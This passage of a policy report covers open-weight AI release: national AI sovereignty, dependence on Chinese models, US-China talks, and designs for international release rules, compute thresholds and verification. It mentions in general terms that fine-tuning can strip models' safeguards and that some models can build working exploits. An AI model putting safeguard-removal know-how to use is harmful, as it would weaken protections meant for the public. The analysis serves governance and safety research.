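|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign closed service | Yes | The foreign company | The foreign company's |
| Open weights in a foreign cloud | Yes, but the user can move the weights | A foreign developer | The cloud company's |
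| Open weights on the country's own machines | No | A foreign developer | Its own, usually bought abroad |
| Model trained from scratch on its own machines | No | The country itself | Its own, usually bought abroad |

### The comparison with Huawei

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks the dependence on later versions and on everything around the model will grow until it resembles the hold that Chinese companies gained over telephone networks. Her main example is Ethiopia. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered the country a $1.5 billion network on Chinese state credit, without requiring the economic liberalisation that Western lenders demanded. Mobile subscriptions rose more than tenfold in five years. But the government had awarded the contract without competition and needed over a decade to repay the loan. It recovered some bargaining power only by splitting the next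 contract between ZTE and Huawei, another Chinese company.

Americans feared that Huawei's equipment hid a backdoor for spying on its users. Sharma points out that no one has publicly confirmed that China used such a backdoor to spy. In her view, China gained its power simply by being the supplier everyone had to return to.

She sees the same pattern forming around AI. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt, launched an Arabic language model with it, and promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chip makers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their products the day it was published in spring 2026. A country that starts with free weights might end up with Chinese chips, a Chinese cloud and engineers who know only Chinese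 tools.

The best reply is that a model is easier to replace than a telephone network. Replacing a network means sending crews to thousands of towers, while a country can replace a model by fine-tuning another one on data it already has and checking that its applications still work. Singapore can do this because it works with several models. IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a government page, lists Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as foundations for SEA-LION, so press reports that Singapore had dropped Meta for Alibaba overstated the change.

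An Indian opinion piece, *Let’s make China work for us, securely* (2026), made a related argument six weeks before Sharma's article. It contends that relying on an open-weight model run on Indian hardware is fundamentally different from relying on a foreign company's online service. It concludes that, despite India's poor relations with China, the cheaper Chinese model may leave India more sovereign than an American service would.

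Sharma concedes much of this. She calls today's dependence "shallow" and says that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. The CNAS figures also weaken her argument for now, because the chips and cloud services used in national AI projects are overwhelmingly American. If free models do increase sales of other products, Nvidia has so far gained more than Huawei.

Her comparison works better as a forecast. She says it would prove right if adapted models, software tools and trained engineers accumulated around Chinese models faster than countries could switch, and if Southeast Asia stopped mixing its sources. The comparison already fits a customer who buys DeepSeek, the cloud and the chips from Huawei as a package. Buying that package is close to buying a telephone network, and open weights help the customer only if it can move them elsewhere.

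### Political content

Chinese law restricts what public AI services may output, and developers who want to sell in China build their models to comply. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that the rules affect every stage of development, from choosing and cleaning the training data to the final fine-tuning. A school in Kenya that downloads such a model may therefore get a refusal or the official Chinese position when it asks about Taiwan.

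Many businesses do not mind the censorship, since it rarely matters when a model is writing code or sorting invoices. Several investigations also found that users can remove it fairly easily. They can train it away, just as they can safety refusals. Customers of a closed service cannot do this, so in this respect open weights do increase independence.

But a slant in a model's answers is harder to notice than a refusal. If a developer left certain books and news reports out of the training data, removing the refusals would not teach the model what they contained. Singapore's 100 billion tokens could teach Qwen a great deal about Southeast Asia, yet nearly everything else the model learned came from material that Alibaba chose.

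The concern applies to American models too. In *Sovereignty by Download*, an essay for a Canadian think tank, Rohozinski writes that a government that asks an American model about its own exposure to American sanctions has given up part of its judgement, as has a company outside China that asks a Chinese model about the risks in its supply chain. Comparing answers from American and Chinese models would help, as would using a model like Apertus, whose makers answer to neither government.

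### What other governments say they want

Official statements mention control and local languages more often than frontier performance. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025) told developers on behalf of Singapore's government that SEA-LION is "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards" and described its purpose as understanding the region. One aim of South Korea's A.X K1, according to its technical report, is to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models". Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, spoke of the "technological independence of Spain and Europe" when discussing a new computing project.

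Some of this language resembles China's. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore said that working with Alibaba would make AI more inclusive and SEA-LION more representative of the region, according to Computer Weekly. Europeans are warier. The CFG submission warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models "simply substitutes one dependency for another", and asks the EU to direct some of its roughly €2 trillion in annual public purchasing to European developers of open models. Rohozinski argues that hosting a model is not the same as owning it, and wants American allies to build their own.

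Few experts think that complete independence is possible. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country can achieve it, because minerals, chips, networks and skills come from too many places. The paper recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies its most vulnerable dependencies and finds more than one supplier for each.

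American open models would serve that purpose as well as Chinese ones. A copy of Llama downloaded in Santiago is as hard for Washington to withdraw as a copy of Qwen is for Beijing. Having both matters most for future versions, because a country that can build on either loses less if one side stops publishing. Sharma complained in September that American laboratories treated open models as a side project. Reflection AI's Beam and Amazon's Ergo have since improved the supply, but they do not guarantee further releases. A Reflection employee argues in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) that open weights turn AI from a rented service into infrastructure that others can build on. Reflection would profit if governments agreed, though the argument applies whichever company publishes the weights.

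Other governments are also becoming suppliers. About 40% of the national model projects now train from scratch, partly because governments fear being cut off. However, about two-thirds of the resulting models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. In Chavez's January count, 43 of 50 national language-model projects had published their weights in some form or planned to. An international rule on releasing weights would therefore affect many governments as developers as well as users.

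A Stanford FSI memo reports that cyberattacks, biological weapons and rogue AI agents have not been central to debates about AI sovereignty, because many middle powers and emerging economies consider them remote, or less urgent than getting reliable access to AI. It suggests this could change if widely available models began to cause serious harm across borders, for example by disabling critical infrastructure.

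## What a common rule on model release could say

The United States and China have both accepted one sentence about open-source AI. It comes from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that adopts its statements by consensus. Their presidents also discussed AI at three meetings in 2026 but reached vaguer agreements, so anyone drafting a common rule on model release would have little to build on.

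### What the two governments have accepted

APEC's digital ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026, in a meeting chaired by China's industry minister. In their statement, they encouraged members to back open-source work that has "strong security assurance through development and deployment" (APEC, 2026). A second APEC meeting on AI repeated the sentence the next day.

Both governments could find something they wanted in the sentence. China got an endorsement of open-source models from a forum that includes the United States, in the same week that Bessent threatened Chinese developers with sanctions. The United States got the condition about security, and it could also cite the call for respect for intellectual property against distillation.

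The ministers did not define security assurance, name anyone to check it, or say what should happen to a model released without it. Taken literally, assurance through "deployment" would be a strict condition for an open-weight model, because other people deploy most of the copies and can remove the safeguards first. The drafters probably meant something less demanding, since they acknowledged that members have "different approaches" to AI policy and listed data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse as risks, but did not mention weapons.

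According to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026), American media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was one of three AI topics scheduled for discussion during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but neither government confirmed this. After the visit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). A protocol that achieved this would have to cover open release. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

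The September summit in Washington does not seem to have produced anything on open models. The White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. Neither Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, nor Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, mentions open models among the outcomes. Both note that the governments had not explained what would count as an incident. Xi spoke on arrival of keeping AI "always under human control" (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026), but that phrase could support almost any policy.

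In November the two sides came slightly closer to discussing model release. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that some minimum guardrails would be good, but that he and Xi had not discussed what the minimum should be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He rejected global regulation of AI the same day (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

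Trump and Xi's clearest agreement concerned the military. Bessent said both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military decision, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. In an opinion piece for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

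### Six designs

An agency's power over developers could range from recommending a test to blocking a release. Neither government has commented on most of these designs, but their existing policies suggest what they would object to.

| Design | What the agency would do | Closest existing rule or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for open release | Approve or refuse each publication of a strong model's weights | China's draft export catalogue |
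| Danger threshold for open and closed models | Define dangerous abilities and require effective controls on any model that has them | AI companies' own safety frameworks |
| Shared testing before release | Test models and give governments the results | The voluntary US framework for closed models |
| Notice and a waiting period | Take notice of planned releases and arrange early access for defenders | Coordinated disclosure of software flaws |
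| List of material to leave out of training | Keep the list and check developers' filters | China's standard on training data |
| Common testing methods | Write the tests and leave release to states | OECD rules on testing chemicals |

**A licence for open release** would require a developer to get the agency's approval before publishing. China's draft comes closest to this because it treats publication as an export, although officials would grant the licence almost automatically. An international licence would prevent harm only if the agency sometimes refused to grant it.

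Washington's current policy leaves release to developers, who could challenge the refusal of a licence on free-speech grounds. Kratsios also wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Beijing would object that the burden fell mostly on Chinese companies while American ones kept selling stronger closed models. That complaint would be reasonable, because requiring a licence only for open release would subject a fairly harmless open model to more scrutiny than a dangerous closed one. Before the summit, Chinese commentators were already attributing Washington's interest in AI talks to fear of losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026).

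**Setting the same danger threshold for open-weight and closed models** would avoid that problem. The agency might set it at the ability to build working exploits for newly discovered browser flaws, or to guide a novice through producing a virus. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would need controls that work against a determined user. The operator of a closed service could meet this requirement with filters, identity checks and monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model would have to show that the model stayed safe after someone spent a few thousand dollars retraining it. Anthropic and OpenAI already have internal frameworks for adding safeguards as their models' abilities grow.

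GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview built exploits at nearly the same rate, so both would probably have fallen on the same side of the threshold. If both had been above it, Anthropic could have continued to offer Mythos Preview to selected security teams, but Z.ai would have had to keep GLM-5.3's weights private. Beijing could fairly say that the rule, though worded the same for everyone, prohibited what its companies do and allowed what American companies do. The rule would also restrict an American company that wanted to publish a model of the same strength. Washington would object that the rule gave foreign officials a say over when Anthropic or OpenAI could sell a closed model.

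**Shared testing** would leave the final decision to the developer or its government. The agency would get a model a few weeks before release, try to misuse it and report what it found. The voluntary American framework already gives the government early access, but only to closed models.

Export rules in both countries would complicate this. A realistic test of an open-weight model includes fine-tuning, which requires the weights. Under China's draft, installing unpublished weights on a foreign tester's machines would probably require a licence. In June, Washington treated even foreigners' online use of Claude as an export. American companies would also worry about theft and distillation, while Chinese companies would worry that Washington might use a bad result to justify sanctions. Agency staff could reduce the risk of theft by working on the developer's machines, as nuclear inspectors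 work inside the plants they check. Bessent's November offer to exchange best practices was much narrower, because governments can do that without showing each other any models.

**Notice and a waiting period** would guarantee publication but delay it. The developer would tell the agency its release date, and selected defenders would use the model before then to find and repair flaws. Similarly, security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. Z.ai gave its chosen security companies two weeks with GLM-5.3.

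A six-week delay would help much less against a pathogen than against hacking, and it would make it harder for developers to compete. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed model in early December, so the delay would have increased its lag to about four and a half months.

Choosing the defenders would be just as contentious. American companies make most of the world's browsers and operating systems, so under this rule they would get early access to China's best models. Washington would have its own reason to distrust Chinese defenders. Since 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies use these reports. The agency could start with defenders that both sides accept, such as maintainers of open-source software that both countries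 use.

**An agreed list of material to leave out of training** would apply much earlier in a model's development. The agency would list subjects such as methods for making a virus more contagious, and supply a program for removing text about them. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that removing such text can make a released model safer in biology. Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro was less encouraging for hacking.

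China already has a similar rule. Under a 2024 standard for public AI services, developers should reject a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. The standard counts content that endangers state power or social stability as harmful, so American officials would fear that a list about viruses might grow to include politics. They might also face a free-speech challenge at home. Beijing would probably care more about the commercial cost, because Chinese companies compete on programming and the filters could make their models worse at it. A short list restricted to biological weapons would largely meet both objections.

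Outsiders can't reconstruct training data from a model's weights, so the agency would have to inspect the data at the developer's premises. It would also have to keep the detailed list of the most dangerous papers confidential, since publishing it would help the people it was meant to stop.

**Common testing methods** would require the least from either government. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's chemical safety data if laboratories follow the same guidelines, while each member decides for itself which chemicals to allow. An AI agency could do the same with tests of models' hacking and biology abilities. Without common settings, two governments could test the same model in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. Japan's AI Safety Institute, for example, badly underrated GLM-5.3 with its first settings.

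China is already promoting mutual recognition of standards, including around the Chengdu meeting, according to SESEC's *China Hosts 2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2026). Washington might accept common methods but object if a Chinese-led organisation such as WAICO wrote them. Beijing would object if the methods included the American tests for censorship and Party talking points.

This design is the easiest to negotiate, but it would do little to prevent a dangerous release, because the most permissive government would in effect decide for all the others. If ten governments reject a model and one permits it, everyone can still download the weights.

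### Why governments count training operations

Under most of these designs, the agency would need a quick way to pick out the models worth examining. Governments have usually relied on the number of computing operations used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. Processing one token takes about two operations for each weight in use, and calculating how to adjust those weights takes about four more. The total is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights in use for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data.

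| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must do | Treatment of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the government and share test results | Same as closed models |
| California's SB 53 of 2025 | More than 10^26, including the developer's later fine-tuning | Publish a report on the model before release and notify the state of serious incidents | Same as closed models |
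| China's draft catalogue of 2026 | At least 10^26, or 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten | Get a licence before exporting the model | Automatic licence to publish |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Exemption from some paperwork ends at the threshold |

Washington in 2023, California and Beijing all chose 10^26, which makes it an obvious starting point for negotiators. But they use it for different purposes. SB 53 is meant to inform the public, and companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. It does not let California refuse a release. The Chinese draft covers transfers of technology abroad and would not apply to a model that stayed in China.

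The European threshold is one-tenth of the American one. Llama 3.1 was too small for the American order but is large enough for the strictest duties in the EU Act.

The EU also has the most developed rule on openness. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and the companies that build on their models. The Act exempts developers from this if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk.

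Not every open-weight model would qualify for the exemption. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that impose separate terms on large users, so Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify. EU law still comes closer than any other existing law to a compromise between the two camps, because it gives open developers an advantage at lower levels of risk and treats them like closed developers at higher levels.

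The rule's weakness is that it uses training operations to separate the two levels. If GLM-5.3 used all of its 320 billion parameters for every token, and Z.ai trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba used for Qwen3, the total would be about 7 × 10^25 operations. Large models now often use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If GLM-5.3 used a tenth, the total would be about 7 × 10^24, below even the European threshold. Z.ai's practice exercises in finding vulnerabilities would add an unknown amount. A model that can build working attacks on Firefox could therefore fall below every threshold based on operations.

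A fixed threshold for training operations becomes less meaningful each year as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the number of operations needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 4 × 10^24.

Distillation has a similar effect, since the operations used to train the original model do not normally count towards the copy's total. A user can also get more out of a finished model by giving it tools and many attempts, without adding to its training compute. Conversely, Moonshot's filtering reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but this would not change the model's status under a rule that counts operations. The 2023 order partly accounted for this problem by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for biological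 models.

The number of operations used in training is still useful for deciding which models to test. A developer knows the rough number before training begins, whereas no one can measure a model's hacking ability until the model exists. An inspector can also estimate the number from how many chips are used and how long they run. An agency could therefore require tests for models trained with more than a set number of operations, add a cheap screening test for smaller models, and base any release decision on the results.

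### One model under several rules

Suppose a company has trained a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, using 3 × 10^26 operations. The figures are realistic, since a model that used all its weights for every token would reach that total after training on about 33 trillion tokens. The model can build working exploits for newly patched browser flaws, and the company plans to publish the weights next month. A second company then trains a model with 300 billion parameters, partly on the first model's outputs. This takes only 5 × 10^24 operations, and the smaller model is just as good at hacking.

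| Rule | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, if still in force | Company reports test results, then publishes | Company publishes |
| US testing framework of August 2026 | Exempt if American, not covered if Chinese | Same |
| SB 53 | Company publishes its report, then the weights | Company publishes |
| China's draft catalogue | Company gets an automatic licence, then publishes | Company publishes, with an automatic licence if the model is in the top ten |
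| EU AI Act | Company must notify, test and reduce risks, and may have to change its plans | Company publishes unless the Commission designates the model |
| Threshold for hacking ability | Company keeps the weights private until safeguards hold | Same |

The larger model has fewer parameters than China's limit, but the draft would still restrict it because it exceeds the limit on operations. The restriction would probably delay the company only slightly. But if officials decided that a model this good at hacking was "malicious code generation" technology, the draft would prohibit the company from exporting it at all.

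The outcome is least certain under the EU Act. The developer must reduce systemic risks, but the Act does not specify whether that can ever mean keeping weights private. The Commission can fine a developer and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would not reach downloaded copies. A Chinese developer might also decide not to offer the model in Europe, although Europeans could still get a copy.

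The smaller model falls outside nearly all the rules in the table based on operation counts, although it can do the same damage and runs on cheaper hardware. Only the threshold for hacking ability would hold back both models. Counting operations can also make rules too strict. The first company would have had much the same duties under the American order or SB 53 if it had used the same number of operations to train a model that was poor at hacking.

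The six designs would also give different results for the larger model. Shared testing would warn governments, but the weights would still be released next month. A waiting period would give browser makers time to use the model themselves. A training list confined to biology would not reduce the model's hacking skills. Under common testing methods, the outcome would depend on where the company was based or could move.

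A threshold based on ability also has problems. Tests can understate what a model can do, and the agency would have to decide whether to measure a model against a fixed standard or against what attackers can already get. A fixed standard becomes too strict as defences improve. Measuring only the added risk is more sensible in principle, but one dangerous release would then make later ones easier to approve. Once a larger model was public, a smaller one would add little risk and could pass.

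### A bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries without frontier developers have little reason to support restrictions, because they would lose access to the strongest weights in return for protection against dangers that many of them consider remote. The drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, had a similar problem. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised them help with it, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

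A treaty on model release could offer a comparable exchange:

- every member receives the weights of capable, tested models under licences that nobody can revoke, with help in running them;
- no member allows its companies to publish a model above an agreed level of danger;
- hospitals, software maintainers and other defenders in every member country get supervised access to the models that stay private;
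- the agency reviews the level regularly and permits publication once defences have caught up.

The last term is the counterpart of disarmament. It follows Seger and colleagues' view that developers should withhold some models at first but not forever.

Both governments already have policies that point towards such an exchange. China describes AI as a public good, but its 2025 action plan supported the open flow of only "non-sensitive" resources. Washington wants American open models to spread abroad, and in May Bessent spoke of keeping dangerous ones from non-state actors. The Wire China calls open-weight governance an unusually promising subject for US-Chinese cooperation, if both sides act in good faith. But a guarantee would go well beyond current commitments. In Chengdu, APEC ministers encouraged only voluntary sharing of AI knowledge and technology, on "mutually acceptable terms".

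Governments would struggle to keep the promise of supply because companies make the models. The White House cannot simply order Meta to publish a successor to Llama. The nuclear system's partial answer is a reserve in Kazakhstan, owned by the International Atomic Energy Agency, of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. An eligible member can buy from it if its normal supply fails. Storing model weights would be far cheaper, and members could copy them without using up the stock. But reactors keep needing the same fuel, while AI users want newer models, so stored weights would lose value. The agency running the reserve would have to pay companies for regular releases or train its own models. Switzerland's Apertus shows that a public project can build a model from scratch, but the model may be far behind the frontier.

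A guaranteed supply of safer models is worth little to members as long as anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free. It would be worth more if companies kept more of their best models closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark, or if Beijing used its new licensing powers to delay releases. The bargain therefore appeals most to countries that expect the supply of free models to shrink.

It would also be hard to offer models that were both safe and fully useful. Developers may manage it in biology by leaving material on dangerous pathogens out of the training data. But a model too weak at hacking to worry a security service might also be too weak to help software companies as much as members hoped.

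Other countries could also reject a common rule as unfair. India refused to join the nuclear treaty, which let the recognised powers keep their weapons, because it considered the system discriminatory. Under an AI treaty, American and Chinese companies would keep the strongest models and their governments could use them, while other members waited for permission to have the weights. Xi's warning about "historical injustice in AI" would apply to China as well as the United States. Supervised access for defenders would reduce the inequality, but the same two countries would still control the models.

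A treaty limited to biological weapons would be easier to accept, because Washington and Beijing both fear an engineered pandemic and neither would have to give up much of commercial value. Developers would use the same filters and tests, and members would receive models with their other capabilities intact. For hacking, where the evidence of danger is stronger, a waiting period is more realistic for now than a promise to withhold weights, because Chinese companies could keep publishing and defenders would have more time than the two weeks Z.ai allowed.

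## Whether a common rule would hold

A rule against publishing dangerous model weights would have to work every time. If nine AI developers keep their dangerous models private and a tenth publishes an equally capable one, anyone can download it, and the nine have gained nothing by holding back. By contrast, when a country breaks a climate agreement, the other members' cuts still reduce emissions.

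### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a general form of this problem. Several people can each take a step that affects everyone. All want what is best for the group, but each must guess whether the step would do good. If it is harmful, one person who overestimates its benefits is enough to make it happen. The group therefore takes harmful steps too often, even though nobody is selfish and the guesses are not biased on average.

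Suppose *n* developers each hold a model that would do more harm than good if published, and each publishes with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*. If each has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five developers, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. To keep that chance below 10% with ten developers, each could have only about a 1% chance of publishing.

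*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the number of developers creating open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number creating closed ones. But only a few open-weight developers can build a model near the frontier, and only they matter for the most dangerous releases.

The formula overstates the risk when developers do not decide independently. If five of the ten were Chinese and Beijing made one decision for all of them, there would be six independent decisions instead of ten, and the chance of a release would fall from 65% to 47%. If Washington also made one decision for the other five, it would fall to 19%. China's draft export controls could centralize Chinese decisions in this way, because one ministry would license every release. But if that ministry misjudged a danger, all five companies could publish.

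Developers' mistakes are also not independent if they rely on the same faulty test, since they will tend to be wrong together. A developer may see less harm in publishing if it expects a rival to publish soon anyway, which raises *p* for everyone.

Developers could avoid the unilateralist's curse by considering what the others' restraint implies. A developer's choice to publish matters only if all the others have decided to hold back, and their restraint is evidence that publishing is a bad idea. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that fully rational people would see this and wait. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious they should be in a simple case, where the typical error in a guess is as large as the typical spread in the true values. With two people, each should act only if the estimated benefit is larger than about half a typical error. With four, the estimate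 should be at least one typical error.

People do not usually reason this way. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants usually acted too readily on their own information, even when others might have known more. They were more careful when only a few people could act and knew the stakes were high, because nobody wanted sole responsibility for a disaster. This is mildly encouraging about frontier developers, who are few and know the stakes, but less so about a company that can point to a similar model already online.

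Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often solve the problem in practice. A single city could probably afford to start cooling the planet with sulphate particles, but it is hard to imagine one doing so against the world's objections. He expects the curse to matter most where disasters are rare, regulation is weak and the technology is new, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

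National laws would not be enough because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, if everyone defers to national law, the country least worried about the risk decides for the rest. An international rule that needs unanimous consent has the opposite weakness, since any one government can block it. A treaty on model release should therefore take effect before every country has ratified it, even though it cannot fully work until every country with a capable developer has joined.

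### Incentives and the lead

The curse arises even among well-meaning developers, and commercial interests make it worse. Commey writes a private laboratory's payoff as π − χ*J*, where π is its profit, *J* is the harm from its release policy and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory takes into account. If publishing a model would add $50 million to a company's profits and cause $1 billion of expected harm, and the company counts only 1% of that harm, it would subtract $10 million, still come out $40 million ahead, and publish.

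A company that trails its rivals usually gains more from publishing its model's weights than the leader does. Few customers will pay a high price for the second-best model, so the company loses little by giving it away and may gain users, free improvements and a reputation, while the leader would be giving away the product it sells. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) likewise describes openness as a possible way to cut costs or enter markets where buyers care about price. OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model but kept GPT-3 and its successors closed, and Zhipu opened its flagship when it needed a way into the American market.

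Countries may behave the same way. If so, a government's view of open weights depends partly on who is ahead, and the two governments could switch positions if the lead changed.

The change in US policy in 2025 fits this explanation. The United States led at the frontier but was losing its lead in open models when the White House began to encourage open release in July. But the new administration would likely have chosen not to restrict open models anyway, since it opposed most AI regulation and NTIA had taken a fairly favourable view of open models before DeepSeek's R1 existed. Competition with China probably explains the White House's enthusiasm for open models better than its decision not to restrict them.

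The Chinese evidence is weaker. Cheung and Wang recount that when Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Dean Ball of OpenAI said he was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Three months later Beijing drafted controls on models in the world's top ten. In a notice for an October article, CNAS (2024) called the draft a potential shift away from China's long support for openness. This is roughly what one would expect from a country that was catching up and had more to protect. But China still trails the best closed models, the ministries would license open releases automatically, and the Manus affair gave them a separate reason to act. The draft would make it easier for Beijing to reverse its position, but Beijing has not yet done so.

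Sharma's comparison with Huawei offers a rival explanation of Chinese openness. A company that gives away its weights to sell related products has good reason to keep publishing after it takes the lead, just as Google gives away the Android operating system. If a Chinese developer built the world's best model, keeping it closed would support the view that openness is mainly for those who trail, while publishing it would support Sharma's explanation.

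For now, a strict rule on open release would disadvantage China more than the United States. If China took the lead, the rule would disadvantage the United States more, and the US government might want to leave. The best time to agree on a neutral rule may be when neither government is sure who will lead in five years, because each would then want protection in case it fell behind, but the US government still expects to keep its lead.

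### Detection is easy and comes too late

Breaches of a ban on publishing certain model weights would be easy to detect, whereas cheating on arms control agreements is usually hard to detect. A developer that wants people to use a model announces it, and testers around the world have copies within hours. But detecting the breach would not reverse it. A government that discovers a secret enrichment plant may have months to respond before the plant yields a bomb, while a published model is usable as soon as it is downloaded.

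Detection can still deter companies. Moonshot has offices, staff and paying customers in China, so Beijing could punish it for breaking a rule. The threat of punishment is less of a deterrent to an employee who uploads a file anonymously, and hardly deters a foreign thief at all. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Companies with closed models invest heavily to prevent theft, according to CNAS. A spy agency that stole a model would probably keep quiet about it, so the theft would be harder to detect than publication, and a rule on releases would not cover it.

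In Commey's model, each route to a substitute for a withheld AI model has its own yearly rate, and the rates add up. As a rough estimate, if foreign releases made up a third of the total for sophisticated attackers, a treaty that ended them completely would lengthen the average wait for a substitute from 1.05 years to only about 1.6.

A rule that prevented harm would have to apply before the upload. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods. Inspectors would therefore have to reach the developer while the weights were still in its data centre, and they would need answers to several questions:

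- **Is the published file the one they tested?** This is easy to check. A standard program turns any file into a short code that changes if a single weight changes, and the code reveals nothing about the model.
- **What can the model do after someone removes its safeguards?** Inspectors would need the weights to test this, and for a company that had not yet decided to publish, they are its most valuable secret.
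- **How did the developer train it?** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains why tests of public products are not enough. They miss models that nobody outside the organisation can use, and they may not show whether someone trained a model's safeguards away or whether the safeguards never worked.
- **Does the developer have other models?** Inspectors would need to know what its chips had been doing, including any work for the army or intelligence services.

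Training records would be especially sensitive. A Chinese company's records could show whether it had trained on Claude's answers, a practice for which the US government has threatened sanctions. An American company's could reveal customers' data or copyrighted books. Either company's records would also show a rival how to build the next model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests ways to verify compliance while revealing less information. An AI system trusted by both sides could test a model and report only whether it passed. That would suit a release rule well, but the technology does not yet exist in a form that rival governments would trust. Interviews and whistleblower programmes have more precedent and can cover almost any kind of violation, but they depend on employees being able to talk safely. Chinese officials have raised the idea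 of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence, and an engineer in Hangzhou who spoke to foreign inspectors might face such a charge. A treaty would have to explicitly exempt such disclosures.

### Three possible memberships

The further the best developer outside a common rule trails the best one inside it, the longer the rule could delay a dangerous release. This gap allows a rough comparison of different sets of members.

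| Members | Open-weight developers covered | Open-weight developers missed |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and its allies | Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab, France's Mistral | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu |
| WAICO | The Chinese developers, and Indonesian and Malaysian projects | All American developers, Mistral, and projects in South Korea, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf monarchies except Oman |
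| The United States and China, with others free to join | All the leading American and Chinese developers | Mistral and the national projects, until their governments join |

The United States and its allies could probably agree most easily on tests, because Britain and Japan already have institutes that run them. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a rule within this group would hold back only the second-best ones. It would not delay anything American companies publish today, and it could push more users towards Chinese models. Some developers inside the group also rely on models from outside it. According to Ferrari, Thinking Machines Lab has disclosed that it used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in part of the training of its model Inkling.

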